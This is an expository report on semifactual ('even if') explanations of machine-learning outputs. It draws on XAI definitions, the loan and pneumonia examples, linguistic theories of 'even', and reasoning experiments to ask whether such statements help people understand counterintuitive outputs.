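# Semifactual ("even if") explanations and whether they help people understand counterintuitive model outputs

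## What a semifactual explanation says, and what makes an output counterintuitive

A semifactual explanation is a statement that a model's output would have stayed the same even if some part of the input had been different. A bank might tell a customer, "Even if you had asked for half the loan, we would still have refused you." The better-known counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, such as "If you had asked for less, we would have accepted you." Both belong to explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build the models, use them or are affected by their decisions.

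Counterfactuals have been studied much more than semifactuals. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, cite a count of 350 papers on counterfactual explanation. Their own search for work on semifactuals found 62 core papers, including some from philosophy and psychology, where "even if" has been studied for much longer than in computing.

People typically look for a counterfactual explanation when an outcome is unexpected or unwelcome, as Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Because people use "even if" when something defies expectations, semifactuals might be especially good at helping them with outputs that look wrong to them. This is hard to test because "surprising" can mean several different things, and because a semifactual is both a piece of information and a way of wording it.

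### One loan, seen from both sides

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as "accept" and "refuse". Each input is a list of features, such as the size of a loan and the applicant's credit score. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the example of Mark, who asks a bank for $20,000 with a credit score of 550. The bank's model accepts him. It refused his friend Mary, who asked for $70,000 with a score of 300, and Mark assumes it would have refused him too if he had asked for more. In fact, the model would still accept him at $65,000, though it would refuse him at $70,000.

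On a plot of loan size against credit score, every possible applicant is a point. The decision boundary is the border where the model's output switches from one class to the other. For applicants with Mark's credit score, the boundary lies between $65,000 and $70,000.

Mark's counterfactual is "If you had asked for $70,000, we would have refused you." For an accepted applicant, this answers the question that McGrath and colleagues (2018) phrase as "How much was I accepted by?" in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*. His semifactual is "Even if you had asked for $65,000, we would still have accepted you." The loan amount is the key feature because the statement changes it. The credit score is a hidden feature because it keeps the output the same but is not mentioned. Mark cannot tell from the semifactual alone where the boundary lies, since the statement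 would also be true if he could have borrowed $200,000.

Aryal and Keane explain a bank's refusal of a $70,000 loan with a counterfactual (the bank would have approved $68,000) and a semifactual (it would have refused even $10,000). Both cannot be true of the same applicant, at least if the model treats smaller loans as safer. The counterfactual fits an applicant just outside the approval boundary, who needs only a small change to be approved. The semifactual fits someone who falls so far short on some other feature that loan size hardly matters. A counterfactual for this second applicant would have to mention that feature, perhaps by citing a higher credit score.

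The second person's semifactual is accurate but rather bleak. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, doubt that such statements give refused applicants much useful information and worry that they make their situation seem hopeless. They prefer to give semifactuals to people like Mark, who can use the slack.

### Exact definitions

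The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* asked for the closest possible world in which the model returns a different result. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Even-if Explanations*, turn this into a matched pair of definitions for models with yes/no features, where the distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ. For a model M and an actual input x:

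- a counterfactual is an input y with M(y) ≠ M(x), such that no other input with a different output lies closer to x;
- a semifactual is an input y with M(y) = M(x), such that no other input with the same output lies farther from x.

So a counterfactual is the least change that flips the output, and a semifactual the greatest change that does not.

*Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) introduces a third type, the alterfactual explanation. It changes only features that are irrelevant to the model, and changes them as much as possible, as in "No matter what your gender is, the decision would not change." Formally, it is an input as far as possible from x that has the same output and lies at the same distance from the decision boundary. In the Mark and Mary example, an alterfactual moves parallel to the boundary, whereas a counterfactual lands just across it.

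A toy hiring model from Alfano and colleagues shows how the definitions come apart. The model starts each applicant at 1, subtracts 2 if the application is for part-time work, adds 2 if the requested monthly salary is under $5,000, and ignores whether the job is on site or remote. It hires anyone with a score of zero or more. Take an applicant who wants full-time, on-site work for under $5,000:

| Input | Contract | Salary | Place | Score | Output |
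|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | full-time | under $5,000 | on site | 3 | hire |
| Counterfactual | part-time | $5,000 or more | on site | −1 | refuse |
| Semifactual | full-time | $5,000 or more | remote | 1 | hire |
| Another semifactual | part-time | under $5,000 | remote | 1 | hire |
| Alterfactual | full-time | under $5,000 | remote | 3 | hire |

Both semifactuals change the place of work, a feature the model does not use. A definition that rewards distance from the original input favors such changes, because they add distance without affecting the output. Only the alterfactual leaves the score unchanged.

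Mertes and colleagues see a use for alterfactuals in checking fairness. "If your income were higher, you would be creditworthy" can be true even if the model also counts skin colour. An alterfactual can rule this out by stating directly that skin colour makes no difference, but only for the applicant whose case the model has decided, so it does not show that the model is fair. Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, give the same warning about a related kind of explanation. If the output for one customer stays the same for every gender, that does not mean the model is fair.

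Artelt and colleagues point out that there is no generally accepted definition of "semifactual". A large change makes the unchanged output more striking, but a change to few features is easier to take in, and these aims conflict. Alfano and colleagues drop the aim of changing few features. Aryal and Keane's 2026 definition keeps both aims. It requires a change to, ideally, one key feature, with the others staying close to their actual values and a result that could plausibly occur. Their method then changes the key feature as much as it can. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, move an input towards the decision boundary and stop before it crosses. Others accept any input of the same class, a difference that *NoMatterXAI* (2024) also notes. This report uses "semifactual" in its widest sense, to mean a statement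 of an input change that would have left the output the same.

Some authors class semifactuals as a kind of counterfactual because the condition they describe is contrary to fact. Mark, for example, did not ask for $65,000, although the outcome would have been the same if he had. In their survey, Aryal and Keane suggest the term "outcome-counterfactual" for cases where the outcome differs too, but they mostly use "counterfactual", as nearly everyone does.

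### Sufficient features

Semifactuals are also easy to confuse with sufficient features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a sufficient reason as a set of features that, held at their actual values, fix the output whatever values the other features take. A semifactual concerns only one alternative input. In the hiring model, applying for full-time work is sufficient by itself. Mark's credit score of 550 is not sufficient for acceptance, because he would be rejected if he requested $70,000, but his semifactual about $65,000 is still true.

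Some formal work treats semifactuals and smallest sufficient sets as the same thing. Artelt and colleagues describe one approach that models a semifactual as the smallest sufficient set, and Bassan and colleagues write that the two notions coincide when the semifactual keeps that set fixed, the other features vary, and distance is the number of features changed. They match in the hiring model, where each semifactual in the table changes exactly the features that a smallest sufficient set leaves free, but they can differ in other models. Suppose a model accepts people when their answers to two yes/no questions agree and rejects them otherwise. For someone who answered yes twice, changing both answers to no leaves the output the same, so there is a semifactual that changes every feature. But changing either answer alone flips the output, so the smallest sufficient set contains both answers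 and leaves no feature free to change.

Kenny and Huang object, on more practical grounds, that a list of sufficient features doesn't show how to construct a meaningful semifactual. If those features are the only ones a person can act on, there is nothing useful left to change.

Several "even if" statements can each be true without guaranteeing that the output would stay the same if all the changes were made together. Dandl and colleagues describe a customer who asks for €4,000 over 30 months and whom a model rates a moderate risk. If only the amount changes, the rating holds from €2,127 to €8,424. If only the duration changes, it holds from 6 to 44 months. When they looked for ranges within which all the features could vary at once, their method returned €4,000 to €5,389 and 26 to 33 months. "Even if you had asked for €8,000" and "even if you had taken 40 months" are both true, but the rating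 might not have held if she had done both.

### Three things that can surprise a person

The output itself may be surprising. Someone with a steady job and few debts expects a loan and is refused. "Even if you had asked for $10,000, we would still have refused you" helps a little by ruling out the size of the loan as the reason, but it doesn't explain what the reason was. Aryal and Keane suggest that a listener will start to wonder about age, income or credit rating, which seems likely, but the statement doesn't indicate whether any of these mattered.

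A person may instead find an output counterintuitive because a feature affects it in the opposite direction from what they expect. The standard example comes from a mid-1990s project in the United States that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one system learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Using this pattern to decide admissions would have steered asthmatic patients away from the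 hospital care that was saving them.

The project did not use its most accurate models, neural networks, on patients because nobody could see what else of this kind they had learned. A simpler model could be fixed by changing its weight on asthma. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on data from 14,199 of the patients, the asthma effect reappeared, and they could delete or redraw it.

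The idea that treatment explains the lower risk for people with asthma is still an inference, though a convincing one. According to the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, doctors reasoned that this is "probably" what happened, and people with asthma may also notice trouble breathing and seek care sooner. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed pneumonia records from 1989 and found 20% lower odds of death with a history of asthma, after adjusting for the other recorded risk factors. They also attributed this to treatment. They had more direct evidence for blood sodium and creatinine, where they could match similar dips in risk to treatments recorded in intensive-care data.

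Such reversals also occur outside medicine. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, found that the word "fit" predicts a negative review of car products. Buyers mention fit when a product does not fit. Qu and colleagues distinguish such features, which reflect something real that the feature alone does not reveal, from features that look odd because the model has learned an accidental pattern in its training data.

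An "even if" statement is a poor way to explain this kind of surprise. "Even if this patient did not have asthma, the model would still class her as low-risk" can be true whether asthma lowers her score, raises it or does nothing, so long as the score stays on the same side of the boundary. The reverse statement is worse, because a doctor told that the model would rate a patient low-risk even if she had asthma will gather that her other signs are good enough to outweigh it. In the pneumonia model, asthma would have lowered her predicted risk further. Dandl and colleagues observe that "even if" arguments convince only people who already know which way a feature pushes the prediction. When a listener expects a feature to have a different effect from the one it has in the model, a true semifactual can hide the difference.

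The remaining surprise is that a large change makes no difference. Aryal and Keane's survey gives the example of a farmer who learns that doubling the fertiliser would not raise the yield, because of the soil. The survey requires that people find a semifactual convincing even though it may seem counterintuitive, because they may have expected the change to matter. Here the "even if" statement directly addresses the surprise, and often causes it. Mark did not object to his $20,000 until he heard about the $65,000. The statement does not explain why the change makes no difference, so the reason, such as the soil or the credit score, has to come in a separate clause.

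### The fact and the words

Mark's bank could give him the same information without "even if". It could write "If you had asked for $65,000, we would have accepted you", or "At your credit score, the model also accepts $65,000." Either way, he learns that the output stays the same under a certain change. Adding "even if" also suggests that one might have expected a different output. If Mark understands the model better after reading an "even if" explanation, the reason could be either the information or the wording.

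To isolate the effect of the words "even if", an experiment would have to take outputs that people have independently judged surprising, give everyone the same true fact about them, and vary only whether "even if" introduces it. To isolate the effect of the fact, it would also need a group that never receives it and a test of understanding that does not depend on how much people liked the explanation, such as asking them to predict the model's output for new inputs. No published experiment appears to meet both sets of requirements, so most of the evidence on whether semifactuals help people understand counterintuitive outputs is indirect.

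## What the words "even if" add to "if": the analysis of philosophers and linguists

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the term "semifactual" in a 1947 paper on counterfactual conditionals. In "The match would not have lit even if she had struck it", the "if" clause (the antecedent) is contrary to fact, while the main clause (the consequent) is true. Goodman thought that a counterfactual affirms a connection between the two clauses and that a semifactual denies one.

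"If it's raining, Peter will go out" leaves open whether Peter will go out, while "Even if it's raining, Peter will go out" seems to imply that he will. It is not obvious how the word "even" makes this difference. John Pollock proposed in 1976 that "even if" is an idiom with a meaning of its own, and that an "even if" sentence is true only when its consequent is true. David Lewis objected with the example of a man whose employer will not tolerate alcohol. The sentence "Even if he drank just a little, she would fire him" does not suggest that she will fire him.

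In *‘Even if. . . ’*, a chapter that revises his 1982 paper, Bennett reports that nobody who has worked on the phrase in recent years takes it to be an idiom. These writers treat it as "if" plus "even", and use "even" to explain how it differs from "if" alone. If they are right, "even" should have the same effect elsewhere in a sentence, so a bank that writes "We would accept you even at $65,000" would still convey whatever "even" adds, without using "even if".

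### What "even" compares

"Even" applies to one part of a sentence, which linguists call its focus. "Even the goats graze on the hillside" compares the goats with other animals, while "The goats graze even on the hillside" compares the hillside with other places.

Bennett's 1982 account starts from the sentence without "even". "Even Max tried on the trousers" is true, on this account, exactly when Max tried on the trousers. But a speaker can use "even" appropriately only if there is also a "neighbour", a claim that puts something else in Max's place, such as "Moritz tried on the trousers". The neighbour has to meet three conditions:

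- speaker and hearer both believe it and have it in mind;
- it forms part of a single more general truth together with the claim about Max;
- it is less surprising than the claim about Max.

For a loan, this means that "Even if you had asked for $10,000, we would have refused you" is true whenever the same sentence without "even" is true. "Even" is appropriate because the customer already knows that the bank refused her request for $70,000, which is less surprising than refusing a request for $10,000.

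Stephen Barker found a case that meets all three conditions but still sounds wrong. Only three students out of a hundred won prizes. Everyone expected Brain and Smart to win, but the third winner was Smith, the worst student in the class. Smith's prize is the most surprising of the three, yet "Even Smith won a prize!" is an odd thing to say. Bennett accepted the counterexample and observed that the remark would be fine if the judges had given out many prizes, going far down the range of ability. He therefore added the condition that the focus must lie further along some scale than the neighbour does, and that its position must be what makes it more surprising, striking or noteworthy. He admitted that he could not give rules for what counts as a scale.

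William Lycan's 1991 account explains more directly why people conclude that Peter will go out. He took "even" to involve a claim about every case, so that the sentence means "Peter will go out in any event, including any in which it's raining." But a man can promise to be polite even if you insult him and add that he won't be polite if you insult his wife. If "even if" meant "in any event", he would be contradicting himself. Lycan's revised account covers only the events in which you would expect the man to be polite, plus those in which you insult him. This removes the contradiction, but "even if" then no longer guarantees the consequent, and Lycan settled for saying that the speaker comes close to asserting it.

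Iten (2005), in *Linguistic Meaning, Truth Conditions and Relevance*, argues that the revised version is still too strong. Suppose that Fritz loves clothes and everyone expected him to try on the trousers. A friend can say "I'm amazed that Fritz didn't try on the trousers – even Max did", although not everyone who was expected to try them on did so.

Barker's own account, also from 1991, resembles Lycan's original one, except that the claim about every case affects only whether "even" is appropriate, not whether the sentence is true. The speaker implies some general claim and presents the focus as an extreme instance of it. This account handles the Smith example, because "all the students won prizes" is false and no other general claim comes to mind. It has more trouble when everyone in a class passes an exam except Neville, the weakest student. It is natural to say "Even Sebastian passed"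 of the second weakest, yet "everyone passed" is false, and the only other general claim Iten can find is the trivial one that everyone who passed passed.

Other writers explain "even" by a scale. For Gilles Fauconnier (1975), "even" marks its focus as the least likely item on a scale of probability, so what holds of that item should hold of every likelier one. This works well for "Even if you were the last man on earth, I wouldn't marry you." If she would refuse him then, she would refuse him in any likelier circumstances. It fails for "Even if his wife smoked, his boss would fire him", said of a puritanical boss. His wife's smoking is not the least likely reason for firing him, because the boss is even less likely to fire him for doing a perfect job. Yet nobody would take the speaker to mean that the boss would fire him for that too.

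Paul Kay (1990) required much less, only that the sentence be more informative than one other claim already in the conversation. This requirement is too weak. If the whole class failed, "Even Sebastian failed" sounds wrong because only Neville was more likely to fail than Sebastian. But Kay's account allows the sentence because it is more informative than "Neville failed".

Iten tries to keep what is right in both. In her account, a speaker uses "even" to instruct the hearer to put the claim at the extreme end of a scale. The scale contains at least one alternative, and accepting the claim gives the hearer reason to accept the alternatives too. The context determines what is on the scale. For the puritanical boss, it contains various kinds of disreputable behaviour and excludes doing a perfect job. For the last man on earth, it contains almost any circumstance the hearer can think of.

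In *Concessive Conditionals Without Even if and Nonconcessive Conditionals with Even if*, Gomes (2019) is not persuaded by Iten's account. Iten denies that her scale is one of likelihood, but Gomes asks what else it could be if one claim on it makes the others likely. He also doubts that hearers go through a list of alternatives. When someone says that Neville won't get a job even if he passed the exam, Gomes thinks hearers need to compare only two situations: Neville passes and doesn't get the job, or he fails and doesn't get it. The first is more surprising, which Gomes thinks is enough to justify "even".

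In the cases that matter for explanations, most of these accounts agree that "even" compares the case the speaker mentions with others and marks it as more surprising. They disagree about how many of those other cases the speaker's claim covers, which matters a lot when the speaker is describing a model.

### The words without the fact, and the fact without the words

If the man in Lewis's example does not drink and still has his job, "Even if he drank only a little, she would fire him" describes a change that would have altered the outcome, so the sentence is a counterfactual despite its "even if" wording.

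Bennett explains this by the focus of "even". In the drinking example, the focus is "only a little", and "even" could be moved next to it: "If he drank even a little, she would fire him." The alternatives are larger amounts of drink. The sentence "Even if he performed perfectly, she would fire him" is about a man whose employer has already decided to get rid of him. Here the focus is the whole clause, and the alternatives are other ways he might behave.

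A bank might likewise tell a customer whose loan it has approved, "Even if you had missed one payment, we would have refused you." This is a counterfactual explanation, because one missed payment would have changed the output. A researcher who collected semifactuals by searching for "even if" would wrongly include it.

The focus does not settle every case. In Barker's example, a speaker who thinks the slightest upset would end a cease-fire says that it would end even if the president got indigestion tonight. Here "even" applies to the whole clause, but the speaker does not think the cease-fire is about to end. Gomes therefore proposes a test that does not rely on the focus. If "whether or not" can replace "even if" without changing the meaning, the sentence is what linguists call a concessive conditional, one whose consequent holds either way. "Whether or not he performs perfectly, she will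 fire him" passes the test. "Whether or not he drinks a little, she will fire him" changes the meaning, so "Even if he drinks a little, she will fire him" is not a concessive conditional.

Behind the test is a check of which combinations of antecedent and consequent the speaker leaves possible:

| Antecedent | Consequent | Even if he performed perfectly, she would fire him | Even if he drank only a little, she would fire him |
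|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | possible | possible |
| true | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| false | true | possible | possible (she may have another reason) |
| false | false | ruled out | possible |

Only the last row differs. A man who does not drink may keep his job, but a man who performs badly will not.

Hearers can often tell the two kinds apart only because they know how the world works. "Even if it rains, they will play the match" means that they will play whatever the weather. "Even if it rains, they will cancel the match" suggests that rain is about the mildest thing that would make them cancel. The grammar is the same, so hearers rely on knowing that rain is bad for matches. Gomes recounts an example from Vidal (2017), *A Compositional Semantics for 'Even If' Conditionals*. In "Even if it's windy, I go to the beach", the relevant scale depends on whether the speaker dislikes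 wind or is a kite-surfer who needs it. People who read explanations of a model may lack this kind of knowledge, particularly when the model uses a feature in a way they do not expect.

Scholars still disagree about whether a speaker who uses "even if" in the concessive way always asserts the consequent. In *The Consequent-Entailment Problem for Even if* (1994), Barker argues that some such sentences do signal that the consequent is true, as in "I'll leave even if you leave", and that explaining them requires a particular theory of "if". Bennett once held a similar view but came to think it was a mistake. He describes an actor whose director has forbidden him to play Hamlet. If he defied her, she would fire him, and she would fire him even if he performed perfectly. Since he may well obey her, nobody concludes that he will lose his job. Gomes replies that the speaker has already asked us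 to suppose that he defies her, and that the consequent does hold within this supposition. The dispute matters little for a customer who has already received the bank's decision, because she does not have to infer the refusal from the words "even if".

A sentence doesn't need "even if" to convey that the outcome would have stayed the same. "We would refuse you at any amount" conveys everything that "Even if you had asked for $10,000, we would have refused you" does, and also covers every other amount. Kedziorski (2013) treats a consequent that actually holds as the defining feature of semifactuals, more so than the word "even". One example is "If Cheyenne had aced the exam, he still wouldn't have passed the course". Replacing "still" with "anyway", or stressing "aced", gives the same reading.

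A conditional can be semifactual without the word "even". Gundersen and colleagues ask whether you would have read the first sentence of their paper if a butterfly in Brazil had had some extra nectar for breakfast. You could answer no, because the nectar would not have caused you to read it, or yes, because the nectar makes no difference. They call the conditional, read the second way, an "irrelevant semifactual".

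"Still" is easy to overlook because it often accompanies "even if". Bennett thinks it marks something one might have expected not to be the case and, like "even", does not affect whether the sentence is true. To test the wording, an experiment would have to compare "Even if you had asked for $65,000, we would still have accepted you" with a version that lacks both "even" and "still", because removing only "even" would leave much of the signal that the outcome might not have been expected.

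### "Even if" and "even though"

König (1986), in *Conditionals, Concessive Conditionals and Concessives*, puts "even if" sentences in a category between ordinary conditionals and concessives, which are sentences with words such as "although" or "even though". As Iten sets out his view, the three differ in what the speaker is committed to:

| Sentence | Is it raining? | Will Peter go out? | Would rain normally keep him in? |
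|---|---|---|---|
| If it's raining, Peter will go out | left open | left open | no suggestion |
| Even if it's raining, Peter will go out | left open | yes | yes |
| Even though it's raining, Peter will go out | yes | yes | yes |

The second row fits König's category but not the drinking example, so Iten does not accept his description as an account of every "even if" sentence. Wording can also make the antecedent contrary to fact instead of open. "Even if you had asked for $65,000" implies that Mark, the applicant in the earlier example, did not. "Even if you ask for $65,000 next year" leaves open whether he will, and amounts to a forecast of what the bank will do.

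Explanations often have to address something unexpected in the actual input. Mark's credit score is 550, so the bank should write "We accepted you even though your credit score is only 550." If it wrote "even if your credit score is only 550", he might wonder whether the bank had checked his score. The "even though" sentence points to a feature Mark actually has and suggests that one would expect it to count against him. It is not a semifactual explanation, because it does not describe a change to the input.

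"Even though" can mislead in much the same way as "even if". In the pneumonia model, for example, asthma lowers the predicted risk. Saying of a patient that "the model rates her low-risk even though she has asthma" can be true, and it acknowledges what her doctor expects, but it also suggests that asthma raised her predicted risk. "Partly because she has asthma" would describe the model correctly, though it would need a further explanation of why the model works that way. "Even though" doesn't show whether the expectation is about the disease or about the model.

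The two constructions also differ in their grammar. König points out in *Concessive connectives in English* that English has "only if" and "only when" but not "only although". A likely reason is that an "if" clause picks out one possibility among several, whereas an "although" clause reports a fact. That would also make "even if" more natural than "although" for telling someone about inputs other than their own.

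### What the accounts predict about explanations

Suppose the bank tells Mark, "Even if you had asked for $65,000, we would have accepted you." The scalar account predicts that "even" will lead him to several conclusions beyond the stated fact. But the linguists' evidence is mostly their own judgments about invented sentences, so experiments are needed to find out what readers of explanations actually conclude.

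Mark should understand the bank as acknowledging that he might have expected a refusal at $65,000. If he had no such expectation, the explanation may give him one. A woman who reads "Even if you were a man, we would have refused you" could reasonably conclude that being a man usually helps. A bank that wanted to convey that gender plays no part would do better to write "We would have refused you whether or not you were a man", because, as Gomes notes, "whether or not" does not suggest that either case is more favourable. "Whether or not" is also the better wording for alterfactual explanations in general, since they concern features that do not affect the model at all.

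The customer should also understand that the expectation is wrong, but a plain "if" may mislead him. People often hear "if" as "only if", a habit that linguists call conditional perfection. A refused customer who reads "If you had asked for $10,000, we would have refused you" may suppose that the bank would have accepted some other amount. "Even" should prevent this by making clear that the bank would refuse $10,000 in addition to other amounts. If so, an experiment that compared only "if" with "even if" could make "even if" look helpful just because the plain "if" misled people. The experiment would also need a version with no conditional, such as "At $10,000, the model's output is a refusal as well."

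Mark asked for $20,000 and has now heard that the bank would have accepted even $65,000. The most important prediction is about the amounts in between. On Fauconnier's account or Iten's, he should conclude that the bank would also have accepted $30,000 or $50,000, because these are less extreme. Bennett's account does not support this conclusion. He points out that erratic examiners might give prizes to some weak students and pass over many others, and that "Even Smith won a prize" would still fairly describe how far down they went. Gomes's comparison of two situations does not cover the amounts in between either. Asking people what the bank would do at $50,000 would therefore show what the explanation had taught them and help settle a dispute in linguistics.

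For loans the conclusion will usually be right, but a model's output can change and then change back as a feature increases. If the bank's model accepted $20,000 and $65,000 but refused $50,000, its statement to Mark would be false on Lycan's original account, provided that $50,000 was among the amounts under discussion. On Bennett's account the statement would be true but could easily mislead. A developer who checked only the model's output at $65,000 would find nothing wrong.

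If "even" marks the extreme end of a scale, Mark might also conclude that $65,000 is roughly the most he could have borrowed. Bennett does not think "even" requires the very end: we can say that even Smith won a prize although Jones, who is weaker still, also won one. Mark's guess would be a good one, but if his limit had been much higher, the same true sentence might have led him to ask for far less than he could have borrowed.

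## Reasoning experiments: what people infer and believe after an "even if" statement

While linguists mostly rely on their own intuitions about "even if" sentences, psychologists have shown such sentences, or just their opening words, to students and schoolchildren and asked what follows, what really happened and what caused it. Most of this work builds on a theory, which the psychologist Ruth Byrne helped to develop, that people reason by imagining possibilities. Psychologists call each imagined possibility a "mental model", a term unrelated to the computer models that semifactual explanations are about. None of the experiments involves a computer model's output, so they provide only indirect evidence about explanations of such output.

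### The possibilities people keep in mind

"If Messi played, Barcelona won" is compatible with three situations: he played and they won, he stayed out and they won anyway, or he stayed out and they did not win. On the mental-model account people rarely start with all three, because working memory is limited. As Espino, Orenes and Moreno-Ríos (2021), in *Inferences from the negation of counterfactual and semifactual conditionals*, describe it, people at first picture only the situation the sentence mentions, with a vague sense that there may be others. A contrary-to-fact sentence brings a second situation to mind because it also implies what actually happened. Applied to statements about a loan, the account looks like this:

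| Statement | What a listener imagines | What a listener takes as fact |
|---|---|---|
| If she asked for $10,000, the bank refused her | $10,000 and a refusal | nothing yet |
| If only she had asked for $10,000, the bank would have accepted her | $10,000 and an acceptance | another amount and a refusal |
| Even if she had asked for $10,000, the bank would have refused her | $10,000 and a refusal | another amount and a refusal |

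In this theory, people also mentally label each situation as real or merely supposed, and they can easily forget these labels. People who think for longer can add the remaining situations. Espino and colleagues point out that a plain conditional and its contrary-to-fact counterpart then allow the same situations, so the table describes what people think of first.

The last two rows lead to a prediction about causes. After the "if only" statement, a listener links one amount with acceptance and another with refusal, so the amount seems to matter. It seems not to matter after the "even if" statement, because both amounts go with refusal. Goodman thought a semifactual denies a connection between its two clauses. Psychologists can test Byrne's version of this idea by asking people to rate causes.

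### What follows from an "even if" sentence

In *Inferences from semifactual 'even if' conditionals*, Moreno-Ríos, García-Madruga and Byrne (2008) gave people sentences such as "Even if he had worn his seatbelt he would have been injured," added a piece of information, and asked what followed. When told that the man did not wear his seatbelt, people concluded that he was injured. People usually draw the opposite conclusion from a plain "if" sentence, that he was not injured, because they tend to hear "if" as "only if". When told that he was injured, people concluded nothing about the seatbelt. Both answers fit the table, since the man is injured in both situations the listener has in mind.

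The first of their three experiments compared "even if he had worn" with "if he wore", which changes the verb as well as adding "even". The verb probably doesn't explain the result. "If he had worn his seatbelt he would have been injured" suggests that he escaped injury, so the verb alone should have had the opposite effect. Another experiment found the same pattern for sentences with "if … still" and "if … also", which supports the suspicion that "still" has much the same effect as "even".

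People also seem to think of the factual situation before anyone asks about it. Vidal describes an experiment by Santamaría, Espino and Byrne (2005) that timed how quickly people read a sentence after a conditional. People read sentences of the form "not A and C" faster after "even if A, C" than after "if A, C". Espino and colleagues report that the same researchers found a similar effect for counterfactuals: people read "There were no apples and there were no oranges" faster after "If there had been apples, then there would have been oranges" than after the factual version of that conditional.

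A refused customer gains little from these inferences, because she already knows how much she asked for and what the bank decided. They are more useful to an outsider, such as an auditor. An auditor who reads "Even if this applicant had asked for $10,000, the model would have refused him" can infer that he asked for a different amount and that the model refused him. People either wear a seatbelt or don't, so sentences about seatbelts can't settle the linguists' dispute about amounts in between, such as whether Mark may count on $50,000.

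### Higher accuracy, and what it measured

*How children and adults keep track of real information when thinking counterfactually* (Gómez-Sánchez, Ruiz-Ballesteros and Moreno-Ríos, 2020) reports one of the few experiments that hold the facts fixed and change only the words. The participants were 54 adults and 96 children aged 7 to 12, all Spanish speakers. An experimenter read each person eight short stories. In one, a boy is awake because his alarm clock has just gone off, and his sister comes into the bedroom to fetch a toy. A police officer who saw this through the window then starts a sentence with either "If his sister had entered silently …" or "Even if his sister had entered silently …", and the listener chooses whether the boy would have been awake or asleep. The listener is then asked whether the officer saw the sister go in silently.

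The right answers are "awake" and "no" with either wording. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Group | Ending, "even if" | Ending, "if" | Facts, "even if" | Facts, "if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 7 to 9 | 77 | 61 | 39 | 51 |
| Children, 9 to 11 | 86 | 68 | 39 | 57 |
| Children, 11 to 13 | 94 | 76 | 57 | 63 |
| All children | 85 | 68 | 45 | 57 |
| Adults | 92 | 85 | 70 | 75 |

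Every group got the ending right more often after "even if" than after "if". A person who hears "if" has to remember the alarm clock to avoid the obvious ending, that the boy would have stayed asleep. A person who hears "even if" can forget the alarm clock and still answer correctly, because the phrase signals that a quiet entrance would have changed nothing. The result is therefore good evidence that children as young as seven pick up this signal, but not that they understood the events in the bedroom any better. The advantage also has no obvious counterpart in an explanation of a model's output, since the bank gives the whole sentence and the customer never has to guess the ending.

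The stories also differ from a surprising output in that each gives the reason for the unchanged outcome before the "even if" sentence. Someone baffled by a refusal doesn't know the reason, like a listener who never heard about the alarm clock.

Children were worse at judging what had actually happened when the wording was "even if". Those under 11 scored 39%, reliably below the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to take "even if his sister had entered silently" to mean that she had. The mental-model account predicts no difference here, because listeners should take it as a fact with either wording that the sister made a noise. The adults' scores fit this prediction, as the gap between 70% and 75% is small enough to be chance. Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues consider whether the children imagined only the supposed situation, but find this hard to reconcile with how well the children chose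 the endings. Part of the reason may be that the experimenters used the Spanish word "aunque", which can also mean "although". A child who missed the form of the verb could have heard "although his sister entered silently".

Adults also got the facts wrong in 28% of their answers. A customer will remember how much she asked for, but a bank employee reviewing other people's files might read "Even if she had asked for $10,000" and remember the wrong amount. Printing the actual amount next to the supposed one would guard against this.

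### When someone denies an "even if" statement

If an explanation given to a customer turns out to be false, someone has to tell the customer. Espino and colleagues studied what people conclude when someone denies an "even if" statement. They gave 83 students at the University of Granada statements such as "Antonio denied that even if Messi had played, Barcelona would have won." The students considered eight conclusions one at a time and judged whether each necessarily followed.

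Fifty-eight percent accepted "Even if Messi had played, Barcelona would not have won", which reverses the outcome. But 52% accepted "Even if Messi had not played, Barcelona would have won", which reverses only the condition. Denials of ordinary counterfactuals caused less of this confusion. In a parallel experiment with 52 students at the University of La Laguna, 51% accepted the conclusion with the outcome reversed and only 26% accepted the one with the condition reversed.

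The students were also divided about what had actually happened. About 45% agreed that Messi did not play and Barcelona won, and about as many agreed that he did not play and Barcelona did not win. Espino and colleagues think people respond to the denial by discarding one of the two situations they had in mind. Some discard the supposed situation and keep the fact, while others discard the fact and treat what remains like an ordinary conditional, reversing both halves.

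The students were answering a logic exercise about football, disease control and investment, while a customer reading a letter from her bank has more context. But if the bank writes "It is not true that even if you had asked for $10,000, we would have refused you", it may leave her unsure whether her application is still refused. The bank could avoid this confusion by writing "We would have accepted you at $10,000".

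### A disagreement about where the possibilities come from

Byrne set out the theory in a book, and a summary of it, *Précis of The Rational Imagination* (Byrne, 2008), drew commentaries from other researchers. Handley and Feeney (2008), in *Semifactual*, grant that the theory captures the data on reasoning but object that it doesn't explain how people arrive at the situations they are supposed to have in mind. For example, the theory holds that a listener takes the refusal as fact, but it doesn't explain how the words "even if" lead her to do so.

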